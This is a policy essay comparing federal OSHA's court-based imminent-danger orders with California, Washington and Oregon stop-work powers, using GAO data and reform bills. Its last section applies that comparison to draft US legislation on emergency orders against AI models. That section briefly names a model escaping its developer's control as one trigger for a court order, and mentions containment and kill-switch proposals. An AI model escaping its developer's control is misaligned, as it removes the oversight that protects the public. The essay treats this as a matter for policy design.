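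The department does sometimes sue over a refusal. *DOL Sues USPS Over Alleged Whistleblower Retaliation* (Occupational Health & Safety, December 2024) reported a case against the US Postal Service and two of its managers. A trucking company's employee had refused to unload bulk mail at a post office in Charleroi, Pennsylvania, because of the condition of the loading dock, and the department accused the defendants of illegally getting him fired. The Postal Service was not his employer, but section 11(c) forbids retaliation by any "person". That matters on building sites, where the firm that controls a hazard is often not the workers' employer.

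Congress could strengthen the procedure. On April 28, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and twelve colleagues introduced the *Protecting America's Workers Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, and it went to committee the same day. The bill aims, among other things, to strengthen protections for whistleblowers, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

### Refusing as a group

Labor law can protect a crew that walks out together over an ordinary safety problem, even when the OSHA regulation would not protect any of them. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", which roughly means workers acting together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), the Supreme Court applied Section 7 to workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and held that their employer could not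 fire them for it, though nobody was in danger of death.

A union contract may take away some of that protection, because many contracts include a promise not to strike. Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act makes an exception for workers who stop in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions". In *Gateway Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Court held that this exception requires objective evidence of the danger, not just honest fear. Workers under such a contract therefore face a test closer to the one in the OSHA regulation.

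A worker who refuses alone and only for his own sake generally has to rely on section 11(c). Tulli and colleagues advise workers to write their complaints so that both laws may apply, for example by describing how the danger affects their coworkers as well as themselves. Deemer and Cornwell, whose case established an individual worker's right to refuse, had refused together, so they may also have had a labor-law claim.

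## States whose inspectors can stop work themselves

In California, Washington and Oregon, a state inspector can keep workers out of a danger such as an unsupported trench by posting a notice, without going to court first. All three run their own safety programs under federally approved plans. According to the Congressional Research Service, a state plan must be "at least as effective" as the federal program. Because this is a minimum, a state can give its inspectors a power that Congress withheld from OSHA's.

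These programs are the closest available test of fears raised in Congress in 1970. Some feared that officials would close businesses by mistake or take sides in labor disputes, while Senator Saxbe thought they would be too nervous to close anything. Washington and Oregon passed their laws in 1973, so employers there have been subject to this power for about fifty years.

### California's order prohibiting use

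California's *Labor Code section 6325* requires the state's Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA) to forbid entry to a workplace or the use of a machine if "in the opinion of the division" it is an imminent hazard to employees. Inspectors follow *Order Prohibiting Use* (1987), a chapter of the division's manual last revised in 2000, which defines an imminent hazard in almost the same words as section 13(a) of the OSH Act. California and federal inspectors therefore look for the same kind of danger, but they have different powers if the employer won't cooperate.

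At the trench, the California inspector would first warn the contractor and the crew, and press the contractor to remove the danger at once. If the contractor wouldn't or couldn't, the inspector would write out an order and wire a yellow tag to the spot. From then on, nobody could go in except to fix the danger with the division's permission. The district manager would also have to approve the order, but only after the tag was up, so the crew wouldn't have to stay in danger while the inspector tried to reach a manager.

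The order can cover only the immediate area of the hazard, so on a large building site it would close a dangerous trench and let work continue elsewhere. If no employee has faced the hazard in the past six months, the inspector can still post the order but sends the employer a memorandum instead of a citation. The inspector could therefore close the trench on Monday even if the crew wasn't due to enter it until Thursday.

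If the contractor asks for a hearing, Cal/OSHA must hold it within 24 hours. The inspector testifies and shows any photographs, and the contractor can question the inspector and bring witnesses, such as a soil engineer. Workers can attend, and the contractor has to prove that he told them about the hearing. The hearing officer announces the decision immediately afterwards.

That is very fast, but the district manager who approved the order also hears the challenge to it, or picks someone else to. Saxbe's objection that an accuser should not also be the judge applies fully here. The manager has some reason to be careful, because the division records the hearing and gives a copy to any interested party who asks. The hearing is probably good at catching an inspector's honest mistake, such as misjudging the soil, but it is much less useful to an employer who thinks the whole office is against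 him.

The order lasts until the division decides that the hazard is gone. An inspector normally has to come back to remove the tag, but if the site is remote and waiting would be a hardship, the district manager can let the employer remove it.

Anyone, including a worker, who enters the tagged area before it is safe or removes the tag without permission commits a misdemeanor. A contractor who sends his crew back in therefore also exposes them to prosecution. When the division hears that someone has ignored an order, it tells its criminal investigators and sends an inspector back. If the hazard is still there, the inspector photographs and interviews the people working beside it and puts up a new tag.

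California's division can also go to court. Under *Section 6324* (2023) of the Labor Code, a judge can immediately grant a temporary restraining order on a sworn statement that a machine or workplace breaks a safety rule and is a "menace to the life or safety" of the people working there. The division can therefore get the order without first proving that the danger is imminent.

### Washington's order of immediate restraint

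In Washington, the head of the Department of Labor and Industries, or an inspector acting for the head, can issue an order of immediate restraint. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.17.130 Violations*, the official must believe that the employer has broken a safety requirement, which a federal judge acting under section 13 doesn't need to find. But the violation only has to create "a substantial probability that death or serious physical harm could result". Unlike federal law, the statute doesn't require the harm to be imminent.

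That difference could have changed the result at Dayton Tire, where the government was right about the violations but couldn't prove an imminent danger. Washington's statute, as worded, would probably have let an inspector stop that work on the first day.

In practice, Washington's inspectors use less power than the statute gives them. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *DOSH Compliance Manual* (2025) reserves the order for conditions that could "immediately cause death or serious physical harm". But the manual requires an order whenever the employer can't or won't remove an imminent danger, while the statute only allows one. The procedure for posting the order doesn't require a manager to agree first.

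Making the order compulsory partly answers Saxbe's worry about timid inspectors, because an inspector who has no choice is harder to blame for closing a plant. But he still has to decide whether the danger is imminent, and a timid inspector can decide that it isn't.

Washington's inspectors are also supposed to accept an employer's promise to fix the hazard only if the employer has established its credibility. OSHA's manual requires only a good-faith effort. Federal inspectors are under some pressure to take a contractor's word even when they don't believe it, because they can only start the slow process of going to court, while a Washington inspector can post the order without one.

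The order prohibits only the dangerous work. If the danger is a machine, the inspector also attaches a red tag to it. As under section 13, people can stay to fix the problem or keep a continuous process going.

An employer who objects can ask the department's regional manager to lift or change the order. The employer can also apply to the county's superior court within ten working days after the order takes effect, and will probably want a lawyer to do so. The court provides an independent judge, which California's hearing doesn't, but the statute sets no deadline for a ruling and doesn't suspend the order in the meantime. A business losing money every day may well be better off with California's process, in which the office that closed it down decides quickly, than with a court that may take longer.

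Like California's order, Washington's lasts until the state is satisfied that the employer has corrected the hazard. If the employer ignores it, the department's managers decide whether to ask the state's attorney general to seek a restraining order. The companion section, *RCW 49.17.170 Injunctions*, lets a court issue an injunction "in addition to and after" the department's own restraint. Much of the wording matches section 13, but Washington's department can restrain work before going to court.

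Defying a stop-work order used to be only a criminal matter. A 2021 law added a civil penalty, up to the maximum for a serious violation, for each day the employer keeps working. The National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, put the amount at about $7,000 to $10,000 a day in its *WA legislative report 2021* (2021). A contractor who ignored an order for ten days could owe $70,000 or more. By comparison, the Nebraska roofer's contempt fine was $100 a day, though that dispute was over documents.

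### Oregon's red warning notice

Oregon's statute is the broadest of the three. Section 654.082 of the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute* lets the director of the state's consumer and business department, or an official acting with the director's approval, forbid the use of a machine or workplace to keep people from being exposed to a condition that would violate any safety rule. The danger doesn't have to be imminent or even grave. A missing guard that might cut off someone's fingertip would be enough. Once the red warning notice is posted, nobody can use the machine or workplace until it is safe and the director has authorized the notice's removal, except to fix the problem as the notice allows.

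The inspectors' manual of Oregon's safety agency (Oregon OSHA, 2016) requires an inspector to get a manager's permission before posting the notice for an imminent danger. If the usual manager isn't available, the inspector contacts a statewide one. This is slower than tagging first and getting approval later, but a phone call should usually be enough.

Oregon's statute lets officials prohibit the use of a "place of employment", but the state's manual describes the notice as a warning that employees "should not be permitted" to work in the area, and wrongly adds that the agency has no authority to close a worksite. The sentence about closing a worksite also appears in OSHA's manual, where it is correct. Oregon's manual implements a 2009 edition of the federal one, so somebody probably copied the sentence without adapting it.

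The statute prevails over a manual, and Oregon OSHA's *Oregon Administrative Rules* repeat the ban on using the place. But inspectors learn their job from the manual, so one who believed the note might tell a contractor that he could legally keep digging. The note would also give an inspector who wanted to avoid a confrontation a good excuse.

The section creating the red warning notice doesn't provide a hearing for the employer. Oregon's ordinary appeal procedure covers citations, penalties and deadlines for correction, and doesn't mention these notices. The quickest way to get a notice removed may be to fix the hazard. The notice comes down after the employer reports the repair and the agency confirms it, by inspecting again or from other information.

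The penalty for defying a notice starts at $100, which alone would hardly deter a contractor on a tight schedule. But as with OSHA's notice, ignoring the notice could help support a charge of a willful violation, which carries a minimum penalty of $11,162 in Oregon.

Oregon has reduced the need for emergency orders in another way. When an employer contests the deadline for fixing a violation, the deadline is suspended only if the violation is not serious. The deadline for a serious violation apparently stays in force, unlike under the federal Act, and any hearing about it takes priority over other cases. The rule won't protect a crew already in a dangerous trench, but it prevents an employer from using an appeal to leave a deadly machine unguarded until the next year.

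### Stronger powers than the one Congress dropped

The Senate's 1970 bill would have allowed an order only when there was no time to reach a court. The states' orders don't have that condition, and they differ in other ways too.

| | Senate bill, 1970 | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Inspector and a regional official; a presidential appointee for large closures | Inspector, with a manager's approval afterwards | Inspector | Inspector, with a manager's permission first |
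| Employer's first review | Reconsideration by the department | Hearing within 24 hours, in the same office | Regional manager or superior court | None in the section itself |
| When the order ends | After 72 hours | When the state finds the hazard gone | When the state finds the hazard gone | When the state finds the hazard gone |
| Penalty for defiance | Civil penalty | Criminal conviction | Civil penalty for each day | At least $100 |

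None of the three state orders expires after a set time, so to end one the employer has to challenge it or fix the hazard. The Senate's version of the power was fairly mild, so if its opponents were right about it, these states should have had more trouble than those opponents predicted.

An order with no expiry date can keep work stopped after the danger is gone, a problem that the speakers in 1970 hardly discussed. If the contractor finishes shoring the trench at noon on Monday, he still can't send the crew down until the state agrees that it is safe, and none of the three manuals sets a deadline for an inspector to come back and check. If the inspector is busy until Thursday, the contractor loses three days. California's rule for remote sites helps a little. The states could remove much of the problem by promising a return visit within a day of the employer's call.

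### What employers complained about in 2021

The debate over Washington's 2021 law is useful evidence because employers who had already been subject to the power had a chance to complain about it. The governor's office requested the bill, which created the daily penalty and a procedure for challenging an order in court. Until then the statute had no such procedure, although the department's policy was that an employer could sue.

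According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESHB 1097* (2021), the department's supporters told legislators that more employers were deliberately defying orders during the pandemic. They called a stop-work order a last resort and said the department would rather fine an employer than see him prosecuted. Saxbe had seen such defiance as a reason to start in court, but Washington kept the inspector's order and made it more expensive to ignore.

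Five business groups opposed the bill in the House labor committee. They said the fines could bankrupt small firms, the standards were vague, and the state kept changing its pandemic rules. They also objected that an employer would have to hire a lawyer and go to court instead of appealing within the agency, and that five days was too short for this. The final law allows ten working days. In the Senate, supporters called the court procedure a clear way to settle disputes over stop-work orders, and opponents focused on other parts of the bill, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESHB 1097* (2021).

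Neither report's summary of the testimony includes an example of an inspector closing a safe workplace. This lack of examples means somewhat more than the one Senator Williams cited in 1970, because by 2021 the power had been in force for almost fifty years and the groups had many members who might have reported a case. But the summaries may have left examples out, since legislative staff condensed each hearing into a paragraph or two. The groups also may not have looked for examples, because they were fighting the new penalties rather than the order itself.

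An amendment by Goehner (2021), in *SHB 1097*, would have required every order to include the full text and effective date of the law, rule or policy behind it, which suggests that employers were sometimes unsure why they had been shut down. The House did not adopt the amendment. Senator Miller had won a similar safeguard in 1970, a written explanation of the danger. Goehner's version made sense for pandemic rules that changed every few weeks, but an inspector at a trench shouldn't have to hunt for documents before posting an order. A short reference to the rule would have addressed most of the concern.

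Critics' best argument also comes from the pandemic, when, as NFIB noted, the new penalty applied to businesses that had defied the governor's shutdown orders. A power designed for unsafe trenches and unguarded machines had become a way to enforce a disputed statewide policy. This wasn't necessarily an abuse, since the virus was killing workers. But OSHA had found no imminent danger at Maid-Rite in 2020, so officials could disagree in good faith about how to apply such a test to a virus. An owner who thought the shutdown was wrong would not have seen the inspector as neutral. Representative Sikes had worried about a similar problem, though he was thinking of unions and strikes.

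### Why death rates would not settle the question

Neither of Washington's bill reports gives the number of orders, court challenges or reversals. In principle, the orders could be counted from agency records. For each inspection, Cal/OSHA staff record in a database whether the inspector issued an order and how many yellow tags he attached. Washington's inspectors keep a photograph of each order in the case file.

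Even a complete count of orders would be easy to misread, because inspectors in these states issue one only if the employer doesn't remove the danger first. A state might issue only ten orders in a year because employers comply when an inspector is about to issue one, or because inspectors avoid arguments. Finding out which would require a record of how many imminent dangers the inspectors found and how each one ended. Washington could probably work this out, since its inspectors have to issue a citation even if the employer fixes the danger immediately.

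Reversals are also ambiguous evidence of how often inspectors are wrong. A California manager who upholds nearly every order may have excellent inspectors, or may dislike overruling an order he has already approved. Superior court rulings in Washington would be better evidence, but employers who can fix a hazard in a day will rarely sue, so the cases that reach a judge won't be typical.

Comparing death rates in states that have the power with those in states that don't is a poor way to judge whether it works. A state with many loggers will have a higher death rate than one where most people work in offices, whatever its inspectors can do. States also differ in how many inspectors they employ and how heavily they fine employers, and a legislature that lets inspectors stop work has probably made other choices in favor of workers. Most fatal accidents happen when no inspector is there, so the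 power could save every worker an inspector finds in danger and still barely change a state's death rate.

A better study would compare similar hazards, such as unsupported trenches in California and in a state where federal OSHA enforces the law, and measure how long each crew stayed in danger after the inspector saw the hazard. It would also need to record how often the inspector was wrong and what the delay to the work cost the employer.

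## Is the court route too slow?

Whether the court route is too slow depends on how many hours it adds between OSHA hearing about a hazard and a judge ruling on it, and on how often employers keep people at work during those hours. Workers can also be in danger long before OSHA hears about the hazard and after the judge has ruled. The best national evidence comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress. The evidence dates from 1988 to 1994, and nobody seems to have published better figures since.

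### Where the time goes

First, somebody has to notice the hazard. In September 1991, a fire at a chicken processing plant in North Carolina killed 25 workers and injured more than 50, mainly because of locked fire doors. Neither OSHA nor the state's own safety program had ever inspected the plant, according to GAO (1994). Letting inspectors stop work immediately would therefore not have helped there.

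Inspectors have become scarcer since then. OSHA had about 800 in 1990, not counting supervisors and trainees. The Labor Department's inspector general counted 846 in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) cites a lower count from the 2026 report on workplace deaths by the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The report counted 618 federal inspectors and 1,033 state ones for 12 million workplaces, or about 7,300 workplaces per inspector. The AFL-CIO and the inspector general may define an inspector differently, so the difference of 118 between their federal counts isn't necessarily a one-year decline.

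Once someone reports an imminent danger, OSHA has until the next day to send an inspector, and the employer may then refuse to let the inspector in. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1990) estimated that employers turned inspectors away at least 1,092 times in fiscal year 1988, or about once in every 54 inspections. The estimate is based on 336 replies to a survey of OSHA's field supervisors and a random third of its other inspectors.

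The inspector then has to decide whether the danger is imminent. About a quarter of those surveyed said OSHA's training had prepared them poorly or very inadequately to recognize imminent danger. The power to stop work wouldn't make a bad trench wall easier to judge. It might make an inspector decide faster, because there would be no lawyers to convince, or more slowly, because the inspector would be responsible for the closure.

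An administrative shutdown order would mainly save time on the next two steps, in which the department's lawyers approve and file the case and the court rules on it. OSHA could not give the auditors any data on how long these steps took. The only estimate is in another report with the same main title, GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1990), which the auditors had published in August. In it, an official in one of OSHA's ten regions said the agency could usually get an injunction within 24 hours, but didn't say how much of that time went to the lawyers and how much to the judge. Twenty-four hours is fast for a lawsuit but much slower than the "minutes" Dominick Daniels had promised the House in 1970. It is also long enough for a small crew to dig a trench, lay the pipe and fill it in again.

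Finally, the employer has to comply, and it can secretly disobey an inspector's order as easily as a judge's. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1991) reports that at least a quarter of OSHA's follow-up visits in fiscal year 1989 found known hazards still uncorrected. Those visits mostly concerned ordinary citations, and OSHA may have chosen employers it already distrusted, so the rate for imminent dangers could be much lower. Since 1997, OSHA has required employers to certify that they have corrected the hazards it cited. GAO had recommended this change, which didn't require a new law.

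### A worked example

The cost of a delay depends on how dangerous the place is and how many people are in it. A simple estimate is:

expected deaths = chance of a fatal event per hour × people exposed × hours of delay

Waiting for a court order endangers workers only during the hours they are exposed to the hazard, so an overnight wait does no harm if the crew is at home.

Suppose two workers are in the unsupported trench on a job lasting several days, and in any hour there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the wall falls and kills both. That figure and all the hours in the table are illustrative, not measured.

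| Part of the delay | Hours in the trench, court route | Hours in the trench, inspector's order |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the hazard | 3 | 3 |
| Inspector's arrival | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | 1 | 1 |
| Legal approval and filing | 4 | 0 |
| Court's ruling | 3 | 0 |
| Compliance | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 10 |

With the court route, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 2 × 17, or 0.034. With an inspector's order, it is 0.001 × 2 × 10, or 0.020. The order prevents 0.014 expected deaths per trench, or one death for every 71 such trenches. More than half of the risk remains even with the order, because the crew spends nine hours in the trench before anyone decides to act.

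The number of lives saved rises quickly if the wall is more likely to collapse. If the chance of a collapse is 1 in 20 per hour, the simple formula puts the benefit of cutting seven hours at 0.7 of a life. That is too high because the wall may well have fallen before those seven hours begin. Allowing for that, the order saves about 0.36 of a life per trench. So the case for letting inspectors stop work is strongest when the danger is both extreme and obvious, which is also when the inspector is least likely to be wrong.

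All of this assumes the contractor refuses to take the crew out until somebody forces him to. If he agrees as soon as the inspector asks, the court route and the inspector's order take the same time.

### How often employers refuse

Most employers do agree to correct the danger. GAO estimated from the survey that inspectors found it necessary to remove workers from an imminent danger about 2,130 times in fiscal year 1988, with a sampling error of 976 either way. In about 2,100 of those cases, or 98.6 percent, the employer corrected the danger without a court order. That is close to the 99 percent that Senator Saxbe predicted in 1970.

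The roughly 30 remaining cases are the closest thing to a national figure for the use of section 13, but the figure is a poor one. The auditors rounded the 2,100 and based both numbers on a sample, so the real remainder could be a handful or several dozen. It may also include cases in which OSHA never petitioned a court, either because it decided against doing so or because the job ended first.

GAO later looked for firmer data on how often inspectors identified imminent dangers, how quickly they persuaded employers to act, and how quickly they could get a court order, but it could not find a suitable source. OSHA still doesn't appear to publish a regular count of its section 13 petitions or of how long judges take to rule on them.

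The survey asked inspectors how long, on average, workers had stayed at risk after an inspector discovered the danger. Of those who answered, 71 percent said less than an hour, 13 percent said one to four hours, 6 percent said four to eight, and 10 percent said more than eight. These are shares of inspectors, not of dangers, so an inspector who saw one such case all year counted as much as one who saw ten.

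The last group, about 27 people, shows that the wait could be long, but most of those waits probably weren't for a judge. Employers failed to correct the danger without a court order in only about 30 cases nationwide, and the survey reached only a third of the inspectors below the rank of supervisor. Some of the long waits must have been for employers who gave in slowly or needed time to make the workplace safe.

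These figures suggest that getting inspectors to every danger sooner would save more lives than shortening the unresolved cases. If, again only for illustration, every imminent danger was as risky as the first trench and had two people in it, cutting seven hours from each of the 30 unresolved cases would have saved 0.42 of a life in the year. Getting an inspector to all 2,130 dangers an hour earlier would have saved about four. If an inspector's power to stop work had made the other 2,100 employers comply just ten minutes sooner, that would have saved 0.7 of a life, which is also more than the saving from the unresolved cases. The real dangers varied a great deal, and the 30 may have included some of the worst, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers.

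### Why there are so few court cases

OSHA may rarely go to court because it rarely needs to, which would make the small number of petitions a sign of success. Most employers don't want to kill anyone, and once an inspector has explained how somebody could die, an employer who continues the work risks a lawsuit and a willful citation.

It could also mean that the procedure discourages people from using it. An inspector who expects managers to hesitate, or lawyers to ask for better evidence, may accept a weak promise from the employer instead. That case would go into the survey as a danger corrected without a court order. Managers may reason the same way, particularly after a defeat like the one at Dayton Tire.

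A comparison with California gives some support to the second reading. According to GAO, state inspectors there used their power to stop work 72 times in about 18,600 inspections in fiscal year 1987, or once in every 258. Federal inspectors carried out roughly 59,000 inspections the following year, based on the survey's estimates of 818 inspectors and 72 inspections each. If OSHA had gone to court in all 30 unresolved cases, it would have done so about once in every 2,000 inspections. But the law isn't the only difference between the two systems. California has its own mix of industries, and an inspector who can post an order in a few minutes may do so even when the employer would have cooperated without one.

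OSHA could settle much of this by publishing how often inspectors recommended going to court and how often the department then filed a petition. If inspectors made 30 recommendations and the department filed only three petitions, the managers and lawyers would probably be the obstacle, but they would not be if it filed 28. The figures would miss cases where an inspector never made a recommendation because it seemed pointless. To find those, someone would have to read the files on dangers that inspectors recorded as corrected and check whether the workers had really left.

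### What the critics object to

Support for changing the law was clearest among OSHA's own inspectors. In the survey, 53 percent strongly agreed that they should be able to shut down operations in an imminent danger without getting a court order, and another 27 percent agreed. Only 10 percent disagreed. One inspector wrote that the time needed for a court order "exposes employees to the hazards for extended periods of time".

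Inspectors know firsthand what happens while they wait, though they might also be expected to want more power. Four of them reported that workers had been hurt or killed while OSHA was trying to get a danger corrected. The published results don't separate injuries from deaths or identify the workplaces. They also don't show whether the employers were refusing to act or making repairs, so we can't tell how many of these workers an inspector's order would have protected.

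The case of ALJ Home Improvement, the New York roofing company, is better documented. OSHA knew the company was dangerous before the second fatal fall, because one worker had already died and OSHA had issued willful citations. The government did not get its court order until twenty months after the second fall.

This is a serious failure, but it's weak evidence for giving inspectors the power to stop work, because an inspector's order at one house would not have applied to the crew's next roof. It is much better evidence that OSHA should go to court sooner against employers it already knows to be dangerous.

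Other critics object to different parts of the system. The AFL-CIO's figures are about the shortage of inspectors, which delays the first steps. The former Labor Department officials who supported the Maid-Rite workers worried about inspectors who wrongly find no danger, and those inspectors wouldn't issue an order even if they had the power to. Open Casebook concentrates on the rule that lets employers leave a hazard in place while they contest a citation. It also suggests that OSHA is willing to settle for lower fines partly because the agency and the Labor Department's lawyers lack resources.

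GAO was more cautious than its survey might suggest. In August 1990 it listed stop-work power for inspectors as one option among many. In *Occupational Safety and Health*, testimony for GAO before a House subcommittee, Crawford (1993) said the idea needed further study because OSHA had no data on the consequences of lacking the power. The following year, GAO concluded that the power helps protect workers and gives employers a reason to fix hazards. But GAO still had too little information to judge how much OSHA needed the power, and recommended only that the Labor Department look into the question.

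### What the defenders reply

The defenders' best evidence is that employers corrected nearly all the dangers voluntarily. If OSHA can resolve 2,100 of 2,130 cases by asking, Congress would be creating a drastic power for the other 30. This is a fair point about scale, but like Saxbe's version, it leaves out the workers in those 30 cases and the power's effect on other employers. An official in Alaska, where inspectors can stop work, told the auditors that employers often correct a serious hazard immediately because they know inspectors have this power.

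Defenders can also point out that the department can get a faster decision by asking for an *ex parte* order, which a judge can issue without hearing from the employer. If the regional official's estimate of 24 hours was right, that is a reasonable answer for a danger that will last for weeks, such as a machine without a guard, but not for a trench. The lawyers still need a sworn statement before they can ask for the order, and an *ex parte* request doesn't reduce the time it takes to write one.

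A third reply is that inspectors would sometimes close a safe workplace. GAO acknowledged that inspectors might abuse the power to stop work without a court order, but it found little evidence of abuse. Federal mine inspectors, who have this power, used it about 1,200 times in 97,217 inspections in fiscal year 1988, or once in every 81. California's inspectors used theirs even less often. GAO also noted that a shutdown might involve only one machine with a missing guard.

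Rare use is some reassurance to employers, but it doesn't show that the orders were right, and the same was true of the state laws debated in 1970. Without figures on mistaken closures and their cost, nobody can compare the harm they cause with the deaths in the worked example. A short time limit would at least cap that harm. If OSHA can usually reach a judge within a day, an inspector's order that expired after a day or two would cover most of the wait for a court, much as the Senate's 72-hour order would have done.

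In a letter printed with the survey results, the head of OSHA objected that the auditors had consulted only inspectors and their immediate supervisors, not the area directors and regional administrators above them. He also thought opinions might have changed since May 1989, because he had taken over that October and made large changes. The first objection has some force, since those managers decide whether a case goes to the lawyers and would know why so few did. The second is weaker because, as GAO pointed out, inspectors still could not shut down an operation without a court order.

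### Attempts to change the law

Members of Congress have proposed letting OSHA act faster against an imminent danger, which would matter to workers at immediate risk, such as a crew in an unsafe trench. They have separately proposed making employers correct hazards while they contest a citation. That would matter to people who work beside the same hazardous machine for years, as at Whirlpool, where the Commission took almost five years to uphold a citation.

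By 1992, the House was considering a bill, H.R. 3160, to change this. According to GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1992), it would have let OSHA impose substantial new civil penalties on an employer who refused either to correct an imminent danger or to remove the workers. OSHA would still have needed a court order to compel the employer to act, so the bill would have given it less authority than mine inspectors and at least eight states had.

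This was a sensible compromise. It would have made refusing an inspector's request expensive from the start, without letting the inspector close the site. A contractor could still have accepted the fine and kept digging until a judge stopped him, but probably fewer would have done so. The bill, which would also have required employers to correct serious hazards while they contested a citation, did not become law.

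OSHA had its own chance to seek more authority in April 1993, when it set up a task force to consider, among other things, its powers over imminent dangers. It told the auditors that it would review the question along with the reform bills, but Congress never gave it the power to stop an imminent danger without a court order.

The Protecting America's Workers Act, which Representative Joe Courtney introduced in the House in April 2025, takes up only the second reform and has no section on imminent dangers. For any violation that OSHA called serious, willful or repeated, the time allowed for correction would start when the employer received the citation, and contesting the citation would no longer pause it. An employer who missed the deadline could owe up to $70,000 a day.

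The employer could ask the Commission for a stay, which would pause the deadline, but he would have to show that he was substantially likely to win and that the stay would not harm workers' health or safety. A judge would have to hold a hearing within 15 days of the request and decide within another 15, unless the employer wanted longer. If the Commission lacked enough members to review the decision, as it has for much of 2025 and 2026, the judge's ruling would become final.

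The usual objection to requiring repairs during a contest is that an employer may pay for one and then win the case. In 1990, GAO suggested a milder requirement, under which employers would only have to provide reasonable temporary protection during the contest. Those who refused would face an extra penalty if the Commission later upheld the citation. This would suit a dispute over an expensive permanent repair, such as rebuilding a ventilation system, if workers could safely use respirators for a few months.

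Faster correction would also somewhat reduce the need for court orders under section 13, because the ordinary procedure could remove more dangers in time. But the correction period would start only when the employer received the citation. OSHA can take up to six months to issue one, and by then the trench would no longer be there.

A bill on warehouse work in the same Congress has a section on correcting violations during a contest, with the same title as the section in Courtney's bill, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. The Senate's 2026 version of the Protecting America's Workers Act seems less certain to include the idea. Senator Sanders's fact sheet lists higher penalties, felony charges and wider coverage, but not correction during a contest or a power for inspectors to stop work. All these bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them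 first.

Courtney's bill would help workers in immediate danger through their own right to refuse dangerous work, rather than through inspectors. It would write that right into the Act, so a future Secretary of Labor could not withdraw it. Workers like the trench crew could refuse if they reasonably feared serious injury to themselves or other employees, without having to show that there was too little time to use OSHA's procedures. They would still have to raise the problem with the employer first if practicable.

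## What the OSHA model implies for emergency orders against AI

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market without asking a judge. Congress therefore has to decide whether an agency can block a dangerous AI model itself or must get a court order, much the same choice it made for workplaces in 1970.

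### Anthropic's draft beside section 13

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would petition a federal court, as the Labor Department does under section 13. The judge would sit in Washington, D.C., according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). OSHA's cases can arise in any federal district, so few judges hear more than one. A single court would at least gain some experience with evidence about AI.

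The draft would require the government to prove much more than OSHA must under section 13, which can apply when only two workers in a trench are in danger. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft requires a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

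Anthropic's policy framework, published in June, takes the size of the harm from California law and requires a catastrophic risk only to be "foreseeable and material" (Anthropic, 2026). Whether the danger must be "imminent" matters more than the size of the harm. Section 13 requires imminence, but its second part also covers slower dangers that ordinary enforcement can't remove in time. An AI bill needs a similar provision, or the government could not use it against a model that was likely to help somebody build a weapon within the year.

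The draft would also have the court rule on every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who test the company's models, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would have to consider the harm an order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A sensible judge would consider that harm anyway, but the company's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose. Section 13, by contrast, directs the judge to the danger and does not mention the employer's losses.

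The draft's effect on the government's other powers is less clear. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft would not replace national security powers or export controls. Those statements are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because the government used export controls in June.

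Cimino has promised to rewrite the draft's language on overriding state laws. He also accepted that the standard for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody uses the power, though he did not promise to lower it.

### The rival bills and Amodei's plan

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the main competing bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23 with cosponsors including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, but no emergency order to halt a model.

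Hashim still considers the FRONTIER Act much stronger. Unlike Anthropic's draft, it sets standards for evaluators and does not stop state legislatures or courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. On this reading, Anthropic's draft would give the Commerce Department a difficult route to an order and close some of the others. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote on the Act and for new language on keeping models contained.

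A third bill, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security act first by ordering the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This is a far looser test than whether a system is about to cause harm. Every trench is capable of collapsing, and many of the most advanced models could probably help with a serious cyberattack if someone removed their safeguards. The department would therefore need a further rule about when to use this power.

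Semafor reported that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill in September but had not released the text. Bernie Sanders was planning a much stricter one that would pause AI development altogether. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, so the next Congress will probably have to start again.

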